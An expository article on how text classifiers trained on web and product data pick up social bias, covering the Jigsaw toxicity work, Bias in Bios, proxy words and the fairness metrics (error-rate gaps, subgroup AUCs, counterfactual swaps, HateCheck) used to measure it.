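# Social bias and offensive material in text classifiers trained on web and product data

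## How a classifier picks up bias from its training text

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. Some classifiers sort reader comments into toxic and acceptable, while others sort reviews into positive and negative or file shop listings under shoes, toys and kitchenware. Websites and shops use classifiers because they receive far more text than their staff could read. Most classifiers learn from examples, and a large share of these come from the web, where people also write insults, slurs and stereotypes. A classifier trained on such text can mark a harmless sentence as abusive because it mentions gay people, or fail to label a biography as a surgeon's because it contains the word "she".

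Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion, found the first of these errors in their own models. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions of their toxicity classifier, which scores how rude, hateful or abusive a text is, gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifier learned to give these scores during training.

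### From labelled comments to a score

The Jigsaw comments come from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, where volunteer editors argue about articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million of these comments, written between 2004 and 2015, and paid crowd workers to judge 115,737 of them for personal attacks, with at least ten workers judging each comment. Dixon and colleagues used 127,820 comments from the same pages, labeled for toxicity instead of personal attacks.

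Before a program can compute with a comment, the comment has to become numbers. The simplest scheme, the bag of words, keeps a vocabulary list and records a 1 for every word on the list that the comment contains and a 0 for every word that it lacks. It ignores word order. A simple classifier then has a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words present and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

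score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the 1 or 0 for the first word on the list, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant that sets the score of an empty comment. One of the models Wulczyn and colleagues tried has this form. It worked better with short strings of letters than with whole words, probably because people misspell swear words.

Training means finding the weights. The program scores a comment, compares the score with the human label, adjusts the weights slightly to move the score towards the label, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Because the label applies to the whole comment, the data doesn't show which word gave offence. If raters mark "shut up, you gay idiot" as toxic, the adjustment raises the weights of "shut", "you", "gay" and "idiot" alike. Later adjustments soon lower the weight of "you", since thousands of acceptable comments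 contain it, but they lower the weight of "gay" only if enough acceptable comments contain that word too. After training, whoever runs the classifier picks a cut-off, such as 0.5, and treats every comment that scores above it as toxic.

In a bag of words, "husband" and "wife" are two unrelated entries. An embedding represents each word by a list of numbers learned from the words that appear around it in a large corpus. Words used in similar settings get similar numbers, so whatever the classifier learns about one carries over to the others. BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018, learned by predicting words that its developers had hidden in a large body of general text. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and continues the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. With an embedding or a pretrained model, the developer needs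 fewer labelled examples and the classifier can handle words that those examples never contained, but it also starts out with whatever associations the general text held.

### Web data and product data

Web data is text collected automatically from web pages, forums and comment sections. Sometimes the labels come from paid raters, as with the Wikipedia comments, and sometimes they come from the page itself. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with something like a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The first sentence of each biography gave the label, and the classifier had to guess the occupation from the rest. No one checked who had written the biographies or whether their subjects resembled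 the workforce, and the researchers say that they do not.

Product data is text from online shops, such as reviews, listings, product descriptions and purchase records. It usually comes with labels, since reviewers award stars and sellers pick categories. Models trained on it can still perform worse for some groups, even though the text looks milder than a comment section. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a model to predict ratings from the text of Goodreads book reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. They suspect the cause was too few reviews of books by women. Their model predicts a number rather than a class, but the same shortage would affect a classifier in the same way.

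### A biased model and an unfair use of it

Every classifier is biased on purpose. A toxicity classifier, for example, should score toxic comments higher than acceptable ones. Dixon and colleagues use the term "unintended bias" for differences not justified by the task. By their definition, a model has this kind of bias when the quality of its results depends on which group a comment is about. In their experiments, they narrow this to comments containing particular identity terms, which are words that name social groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf".

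They use "unfairness" to describe how a model is applied. Suppose three websites use the same model, which scores every comment with the word "gay" above the cut-off, whatever else the comment contains. The first website deletes everything above the cut-off. This makes it hard to discuss any subject in which the word comes up, so it treats people who write about those subjects unfairly. The second holds all comments for review, and its moderators start with the highest scores. Comments with "gay" in them are read first and appear first, while people who did not use the word wait longer. The third reviews comments in groups and publishes each batch all at once, so the bias may not harm any author.

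Most experiments measure bias in a model without examining how the model would be used. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a specific use, recruitment. Their bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test set and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of these surgeons, but they would make up only 11.6% of the list a recruiter got by using the classifier to find surgeons, so the existing imbalance would grow. If the same classifier were used only to count occupations in a web archive, the error would remain, but nobody would lose a job opportunity because of it.

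### Where bias gets in

The most obvious source of bias is the text itself. If people on a site mention a group mainly when they insult it, the group's name becomes a good predictor of insults. The labels can add more bias, because raters apply different standards. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), describes a comparison in which amateur raters were more likely than experts to call a tweet toxic.

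A classifier built on a pretrained model or embeddings picks up associations from text that its developer never saw. Garg and colleagues think this limits any repair, since a toxicity classifier can hardly be less biased than the language model it is built on. A newer source of bias is the teacher model, a large language model that writes or labels training examples for a smaller classifier, the student. The student can learn the teacher's stereotypes from those examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studies a similar process, which it calls bias inheritance, in models trained on text they had generated themselves.

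The choice of which text to collect can badly bias a classifier, and it is easy to overlook. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so researchers who want enough abusive examples to train on search where they expect to find them. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) quotes one estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, who built one of the most widely used datasets, gathered 130,000 tweets that contained at least one of seventeen chosen terms, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Many of the tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and a good number of those were sexist. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers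 read a sample by hand, they judged at most 5% to be abusive.

The same mechanism works just as well on identity terms, where bias is a greater concern than it is with football fans. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts.

### Prejudice and offensive material

Web text contains slurs and insults as well as prejudices about groups, and a classifier can learn either without the other. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists stereotypes, along with derogatory and exclusionary language, among the things that models learn from uncurated internet text.

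A toxicity classifier has to learn that certain words are insults, so its training set must include offensive vocabulary. Wiegand and colleagues listed the ten words most strongly tied to abuse in two collections of tweets. In the collection closest to a random sample, the list consists of swear words, insults and slurs, which a classifier is meant to learn. In the Waseem and Hovy collection, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". A classifier trained on that collection learns to associate these words with abuse because of how the tweets were collected. When this happens with a group's name, the result in practice is prejudice, because the classifier treats a mention of the group as evidence of abuse.

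Slurs are useful for detecting toxicity but not for sorting reviews by product. They still enter a product classifier's vocabulary like any other word, and may affect its output wherever they happen to correlate with a class. The classifier cannot repeat them because it outputs only a class and a score, but a teacher model that writes training examples can.

Social bias and offensive material also interact. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate-speech classifiers and found that one, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of the thirteen wrongly flagged statements contained slurs that members of the group had reclaimed for use among themselves. The model had correctly learned that these words are slurs, but its errors were still biased because the people most likely to use the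 words harmlessly belong to the group they insult.

### The word "gay" in the Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues counted how often identity terms occur in their Wikipedia comments. "Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. Those percentages describe how common the word is. The classifier needs the reverse: how likely a comment is to be toxic, given that it contains the word. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, provided that the overall share of toxic comments is known. In the general test set, which comes from the same source as the training comments, that share is 9.6%. So

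P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

Out of 10,000 comments, about 960 are toxic, and about 29 of those (3%) contain "gay". The word appears in 50 comments altogether, so 21 of the comments that contain it, or 42%, are acceptable.

A classifier whose only input is whether a comment contains the word "gay" cannot tell one comment with the word from another. The best it can do is score every comment with the word at 0.58 and every other comment at about 0.09. With the cut-off at 0.5, it flags all 50 comments that contain the word. Its false positive rate for these comments, the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags, is therefore 100%. Flagging them is still the more accurate option, because it produces 21 mistakes, while letting them through would produce 29. Training that minimises mistakes will therefore produce a classifier that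 flags them all.

The same sum for other words in the count gives the last column below.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Comments with the word that are toxic (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
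| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

These figures are rough because the published counts are heavily rounded. For "gay", the rounding alone would allow anything from about 44% to 75%. The order of magnitude is still reliable enough, as is the contrast between "gay" and "heterosexual". The table also shows how crude a cut-off is. Because 48% of the comments containing "queer" are toxic, a one-word classifier would let them all through. If that share were ten percentage points higher, it would flag them all.

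The one-word classifier is an extreme case. Real classifiers use thousands of words, and in a long comment the others can outweigh "gay". A short sentence such as "I am a gay man" comes close to the one-word case because it has few other words. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on the same Wikipedia comments and tested it on short sentences made from templates. It flagged nearly every acceptable sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual", as the one-word classifier would. But on real comments held back from training, its false positive rate for "homosexual" was 8.2%.

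The 9.6% does not reflect how common toxic comments are on Wikipedia. Wulczyn and colleagues found that only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were personal attacks, too few to train on comfortably, so they added 78,126 comments that blocked users had written around the time of their blocks, of which 16.9% were attacks. Wiegand and colleagues classify the later toxicity data, with its 9.6%, as the product of the same sort of boosted sampling. If toxic and acceptable comments each used "gay" as often as before, but only 0.9% of comments were toxic, then 10,000 comments would contain 90 toxic ones, about 3 with the word, and 9,910 acceptable ones, about 23 with the word. The share of toxic comments among those with "gay" would drop from 58% to roughly 10%, well below the cut-off. The 10% is only an illustration, because attacks and toxicity are not quite the same thing and blocked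 users may well favour particular insults. Still, a good part of the link between the word and the label seems to come from how the comments were gathered.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more data from the same source would not change the 58%, which is already a sound estimate for that source. Every term in Bayes' rule is a share, and the shares stay the same as the collection grows. With a million comments instead of 10,000, the word would occur in 5,000 of them, and about 2,880 of those would be toxic. The classifier would still estimate 58%, with more certainty than before.

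Chen and colleagues give a general version of this argument for gaps in error between two groups. They split the error for each group into three parts. Noise (N) is what even the best possible predictor would get wrong with the information available. Bias (B), in the statistician's narrower sense, is the error of a model too simple to fit the pattern. Variance (V) comes from the luck of which examples landed in the training set. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

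gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

More examples of the same kind reduce the part of a classifier's error that comes from variance, but not the parts that come from bias and noise. The error for a group follows a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples. The first term approaches zero as n grows, leaving δ. Chen and colleagues used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. More data may be the best remedy when the training set is small, but their fitted curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives.

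For the one-word classifier, the 21 acceptable comments are noise in this sense. A classifier that takes context into account has more information, and so less noise. Dixon and colleagues blame their model's behaviour on a shortage of data. They argue that the network could have learned to tell an insult from a neutral mention, but saw too few neutral mentions to be penalised for confusing them. On that view, a larger collection should help somewhat, because it would contain more neutral mentions even if their proportion stayed the same. Recent results are not encouraging. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 160,000 news comments. Overall, a toxic comment scored higher than an acceptable one 94% of the time. When the acceptable comment mentioned gay or lesbian people and the toxic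 one mentioned no group, that fell to 80%. The test set had only 129 comments about gay or lesbian people, and a result from one training size cannot show how much more data would help, but a pretrained model and 160,000 examples were evidently not enough to remove the bias.

Some links between text and label may get stronger as a dataset grows. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, cite earlier work that found this pattern in the accidental regularities annotators leave in a dataset. They define such a link as any case where the probability of a label given some attribute of the text differs from the label's overall probability, so 58% against 9.6% qualifies. They also warn that a link in the data does not prove that a given model relies on it. BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative, used different sets of shortcuts after training on the same sentence pairs.

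A better model does not remove discrimination that is already in the labels. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) shows that a model which predicts its training labels without error has exactly the discrimination that the labels have. Adding text of a different kind can change the balance of the training data. Examples are the acceptable sentences from encyclopedia articles that Dixon and colleagues added and, in the Goodreads case, extra reviews of books by women.

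### Why deleting the word does not help much either

Removing a word such as "gay" from the training text to reduce bias can leave other clues to the group it describes. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and gendered pronouns from their biographies. They then trained separate classifiers to predict the subject's gender from the remaining text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. Random guessing would have been right half the time, but a bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%.

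Other words, known as proxies, stood in for the deleted ones. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". In these biographies, "husband" mostly indicates a woman. The occupation classifier gave more weight to "women" after the deletion than before, in all 28 occupations. This can be expected when training rewards accuracy, because if gender helps to predict the label and the best clue to gender is gone, the next best clue becomes more useful.

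The deletion narrowed the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between men and women in the share of true cases that the classifier recognises, and barely reduced accuracy. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and they still followed the existing gender imbalance. For the bag-of-words representation, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74.

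Deleting identity terms from the Wikipedia comments did not lower the false positive rate. Panda and colleagues replaced the terms in the training text with a blank and fine-tuned BERT on the result. On the template sentences, the false positive rate averaged over about fifty identity terms was 7.69%, compared with 7.31% when they left the terms in. They attribute this to pretraining, when BERT learned to predict hidden words from their surroundings and so came to associate "gay" with the words that tend to appear around it. Those words still carried the toxic label during fine-tuning, so, they argue, BERT could still link "gay" to toxicity when it appeared in a test sentence.

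De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network that used embeddings on biographies without the word "she". When a test biography contained "she", the network gave the word a great deal of weight, more than a network that had seen it in training.

Panda and colleagues then blanked out the neighbours as well. To find them they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

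PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

For "gay", the words with the highest values include slurs and "die", as well as "lesbian", "sexuality" and "homophobia". With these words removed, the average false positive rate fell to 1.81% on the template sentences and from 3.55% to 1.69% on real comments. Proxies therefore explain much of the bias that remains after simple deletion. However, the method needs an initial list of identity terms and finds only single words that occur alongside them. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in their dataset of biographies by its correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

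## How bias in a classifier is measured

To measure unintended bias, a researcher has to choose what counts as good performance, which groups to compare and what text to test on. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on social bias in language processing and found 26 measures that compare a model's performance across groups. A classifier can be biased by one of these measures but not by another.

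### Gaps in error rates

Suppose a website tests its toxicity classifier on 10,000 acceptable comments. Of these, 9,600 do not mention Muslims, and the classifier flags 480 of them. The other 400 do mention Muslims, and it flags 40. The false positive rate (FPR) is

FPR = acceptable comments flagged / all acceptable comments,

which comes to 5% for the 9,600 and 10% for the 400. The false positive gap is the difference, 5 percentage points. The false negative gap compares the groups' false negative rates (FNR):

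FNR = toxic comments missed / all toxic comments.

Bias in a classifier's false negatives cannot be inferred from bias in its false positives, or vice versa. Czarnowska and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify sentences as positive or negative. A measure based on false negatives showed a marked bias on sentences that mention cisgender people, but the same measure based on false positives showed none.

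Some researchers instead report a ratio, saying for example that the website's classifier is "twice as likely" to flag an acceptable comment about Muslims. Ratios are misleading when both rates are low. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling, but it means that only one more acceptable comment in a thousand is flagged.

The standard definitions come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the classifier's output and A for the group. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if

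P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 0, this definition requires equal false positive rates, and for y = 1 it requires equal true positive rates and therefore equal false negative rates. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) combines the gaps in false positive and true positive rates into a single number by averaging their sizes.

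Equal opportunity keeps only the requirement for y = 1. The equal-opportunity gap is therefore

gap = TPR₁ − TPR₀,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the classifier recognises. For the surgeons in *Bias in Bios*, with women as group 1, it is −16.5 points. The gap leaves out false positives altogether. That makes sense when a 1 is something people want, such as a loan or a place on a recruiter's list. In toxicity detection a 1 means that the comment is toxic, and an author with an acceptable comment has more to fear from the false positive rate. Anyone who carries the formula over unchanged will measure missed abuse and overlook wrongful deletion.

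All these measures rely on the labels being correct. If raters marked harmless comments about a group as toxic and a classifier repeats their mistakes, those errors will be counted as correct. Hardt and colleagues also prove that measures using only labels, groups and outputs cannot distinguish two situations that produce identical statistics on those three, even if the situations have different causes and one is arguably fairer.

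With fifty identity terms there are fifty gaps to look at. Dixon and colleagues add them up in what they call the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the rate over the whole test set and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing the term t. A matching sum covers false negatives. The total does not show which terms cause the trouble, or whether their rates are too high or too low. It also grows with the number of terms, and Czarnowska and colleagues got much lower values after correcting for that. The published totals are hard to read for another reason. Dixon and colleagues report 74.13 for their baseline model, although fifty or so differences between rates cannot add up to more than about 50. The figure must cover several of the ten copies they trained, or use percentages.

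Worst-group accuracy goes the other way and keeps only the lowest figure:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (texts in g classified correctly / all texts in g).

Reporting the lowest accuracy among the groups prevents good results for a large group from offsetting bad results for a small one. But accuracy combines false positives and false negatives. In a group where 11% of the comments are toxic, a classifier that flags nothing is 89% accurate. One solution is to define the groups by both identity and label. The accuracy for "acceptable comments that mention Muslims" is then one minus their false positive rate. Even so, the lowest accuracy gives no information about the other groups.

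### Measures that need no cut-off

Error rates, and the gaps between them, depend on the cut-off score that a website chooses. AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

Calculating the AUC separately for each group can conceal a bias. Dixon and colleagues show this with an invented classifier and three sets of comments, containing the words "tall", "average" and "short". The classifier gives much higher scores to comments with "short", whether or not they are toxic. The AUC within each set is still 0.93, because comments with "short" are compared only with each other and their scores are all inflated in the same way. When the sets are combined, the AUC drops to 0.79 because many harmless comments with "short" score higher than toxic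 comments with "tall". The combined AUC indicates a problem but not which word is responsible.

Their solution was the pinned AUC. To calculate it for "short", they mix equal numbers of comments containing the word and comments drawn from the whole collection, then take the AUC of the mixture. The pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short".

The same team later advised against using pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They tested an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, on a set of template sentences. The set included 1,514 sentences with the word "gay", half of them toxic. The team randomly deleted half of the acceptable ones, which left 1,136 sentences, about two-thirds of them toxic. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not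 changed.

This happens because pinned AUC averages over four kinds of pair. The toxic and the acceptable comment can each come from the group or from the general sample. Perspective's bias appeared in pairs of an acceptable sentence with "gay" and a toxic sentence from the general sample. These make up 25% of all pairs in the balanced set but only about 17% after the deletion, so the poor result on them has less weight in the average. Because the share of toxic comments differs between groups in real data, pinned AUCs for different groups are not comparable.

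*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) instead reports the component AUCs separately, with three for each group. In their definitions, "positive" means toxic, and "background" means every comment that does not mention the group.

| Measure | Toxic comments come from | Acceptable comments come from | A low value points to |
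|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | false negatives for the group |

For template sentences with the word "homosexual", the early version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0. Its BPSN AUC was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from chance, which means that an acceptable sentence with the word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. Surana's 80% figure for comments about gay and lesbian people comes from the same kind of comparison.

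None of these AUCs changes unless an acceptable comment actually overtakes a toxic one. Imagine that acceptable comments score 0.3 if they mention the group and 0.1 if they don't, while every toxic comment scores above 0.8. All three AUCs are 1, yet a cautious website with a cut-off of 0.2 would flag every comment that mentions the group. For such cases Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. For acceptable comments it is

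AEG = ½ − P(a background comment scores higher than a comment about the group),

and they calculate a second one for toxic comments. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither side tends to score higher. In the example above, it is 0.5. But it would also be 0.5 if the scores were 0.11 and 0.10, because it records how consistent a shift is and not how large. And if a group's scores are more spread out than everyone else's but centred on the same value, it stays close to zero.

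Three AUCs for each of a dozen groups make a long table, and contests need a single ranking. According to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), Google's Conversation AI team introduced a combined score for a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The version in *HateXplain* (2020), which presents a hate-speech dataset, is

Mₚ = ((1/N) Σₛ mₛᵖ)^(1/p),

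where mₛ is the AUC for group s and N is the number of groups, nine in the competition and ten in *HateXplain*. A negative p gives most weight to the lowest values. With p = −5, eight groups at 0.95 and one at 0.60 combine to 0.83, whereas their ordinary average is 0.91. The score penalises neglect of one group more than an average does, but a reader still cannot tell from it which group came off badly.

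### The effect of changing one word

Comments about gay people may differ from other comments in length, subject or anger, and any of these could account for part of a gap in error rates. A swap test removes such differences by changing only the name or identity term and recording what happens to the score. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define the counterfactual token fairness gap of a sentence x as

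gap(x) = average over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where f is the classifier's score and the x′ are copies of the sentence with other identity terms in place of the original one. Their baseline classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a difference of 0.96. The calculation requires no labels.

The comparison is valid only if both versions of a sentence deserve the same score, and sometimes they don't. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. The researchers expect fewer such pairs among comments that raters called acceptable, so they focus on those comments.

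A gap of zero also does not prove that a classifier works well. A program that flags everything has a gap of zero. So does a classifier that replaces every identity term with the same blank, even if it then relies on the neighbouring words, as BERT appeared to do after Panda and colleagues blanked out the terms. A classifier can also have equal error rates but fail the swap test. If people use two terms in entirely different contexts, the classifier may be right about every comment people actually write and wrong about the swapped versions.

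For names, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, take real comments containing "he" or "she" and put the names of well-known people in place of the pronoun. They calculate four figures:

- Score sensitivity is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all sentences x, where xₙ is the sentence with the name n. It keeps its sign, so a name that raises some scores and lowers others can average out to nothing.
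- Score deviation is the standard deviation of a sentence's scores across all the names, averaged over the sentences.
- Score range is a sentence's highest score minus its lowest, averaged in the same way.
- Label distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over the names, where A is the set of sentences the classifier flags before the swap and B the set it flags afterwards. It is the only one of the four that depends on a cut-off.

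Because names also have meanings, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to get different scores. The researchers therefore trust averages over many sentences more than any one pair.

### How many examples a measurement needs

The website found a false positive rate of 10% from 400 comments. With another 400 it would have found a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that also works for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are compatible with an observed share p̂ among n comments:

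[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 40 wrongly flagged comments out of 400 acceptable comments about Muslims, the 95% confidence interval is 7.4% to 13.3%. For 480 out of 9,600 other acceptable comments, it is 4.6% to 5.5%. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the test set had only 40 acceptable comments about Muslims and the classifier flagged 4, the rate would still be 10%, but the interval would run from about 4% to 23%. The true rate could then be below the 5% for other comments or more than four times as high, so the test would not show whether the classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims more often.

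Small groups also distort any measure based on the highest or lowest group score. Suppose a classifier's true rate of false positives is 5% for each of ten groups, and it is tested on 40 acceptable comments from each. On average, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 10 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of ten noisy figures.

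Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual summary measures of disparity all exaggerate for this reason. For the variance between groups they can state the excess exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' figures.

So they subtract an estimate of the last term. To calculate a confidence interval, they redraw the test set at random many times, which adds more noise, so they subtract a second time. On a census dataset that researchers often use to test for unfairness, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, and the corrected one did not.

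The same doubt hangs over stereotype benchmarks, which are collections of sentences written to reveal a particular prejudice. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, looked at WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Some sentences fit gender stereotypes, such as a male doctor, and others go against them. He asks how many sentences it takes to establish, with 95% confidence, that a program does better on the stereotypical half. If the measured difference is δ, his answer is

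n > (2σ² + 4δ/3) × ln 40 / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single sentence's contribution. For a difference of 5 points he gets 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, and he concludes that existing benchmarks can establish only the most egregious biases.

That is too pessimistic, because Ethayarajh sets σ² at its maximum of 4, which would require a program that gets every sentence wrong. For a program that is wrong a quarter of the time, σ² is about 1 and the formula gives roughly 3,050 sentences, slightly fewer than WinoBias has. He says a tighter formula might exist but expects that small biases would still be undetectable, and he would prefer to write larger benchmarks. His warning does hold for test sets with a few dozen examples per group.

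With a very large test set, even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant. In the sentiment experiments of Czarnowska and colleagues, nationality affected the results less than any other attribute they tried. Yet for one of their classifiers, a significance test put the odds of such differences arising by chance at about 1 in 70 trillion. Readers therefore need to know how big a difference is as well as whether it is significant.

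### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that equal reliability made unequal error rates unavoidable because the groups reoffended at different rates (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data).

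Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any classifier with two classes:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate (the share of true cases in the group) and PPV is precision (the share of flagged cases that are true). If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

The effect can be large when classifying toxic comments. Adragna and colleagues report that, in a collection of news comments, raters marked about 28% of comments about Black people as toxic, against about 11% of comments overall. Suppose a classifier has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% on both sets of comments.

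| Per 1,000 comments | About Black people | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 280 | 110 |
| Toxic and flagged (80% of the toxic ones) | 224 | 88 |
| All flagged, at 80% precision | 280 | 110 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 56 | 22 |
| Acceptable | 720 | 890 |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 2.5% |

An acceptable comment about Black people is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the other column, although precision is the same in both. Lowering the first column's false positive rate to 2.5% while still catching 80% of the toxic comments would make the error rates match, but it would raise that column's precision to about 93%, so precision would then differ. Both the error rates and precision can match only if the base rates are equal or the classifier never flags an acceptable comment.

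Fairness measures also conflict when scores are used without a cut-off. Chouldechova cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about calibrated scores, where a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being a true case in every group. If the proportion of true cases differs between two groups, the groups' average scores cannot match both among true cases and among other cases.

The choice between the criteria depends on what happens to flagged text. If a website deletes it automatically, people lose acceptable comments to false positives, so the false positive gap matters most. If moderators read everything the classifier flags, unequal precision means a flag is less reliable for one group than for another. In either case, the base rates may be unreliable, because they depend on how the comments were collected and who labelled them.

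### Templates, HateCheck and real comments

Test sentences are easiest to produce from templates. Dixon and colleagues wrote sentences with a gap, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the gap with each of about fifty identity terms. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so differences in score must come from the term. But the examples share a limited stock of templates, so they are not independent, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were will be too narrow. The sentences are also much simpler than what people write.

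Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck*, a more careful test of the same type, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They listed 59 abilities that a hate-speech classifier should have and kept 29 that they could test with clear-cut examples. Eighteen of the tests use hateful text, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven use harmless text that resembles it, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", reclaimed slurs, and posts that quote hate to condemn it. Most cases come from templates filled with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators judged each of 3,901 cases. The researchers dropped every case on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all others from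 the same template, leaving 3,728.

The first results show why a gap between groups should always be reported with the error rates. A BERT model trained on tweets was clearly biased. It classified 35% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, scored between 23% and 28% for each of the seven groups. Its gaps were small because it labeled nearly everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful cases.

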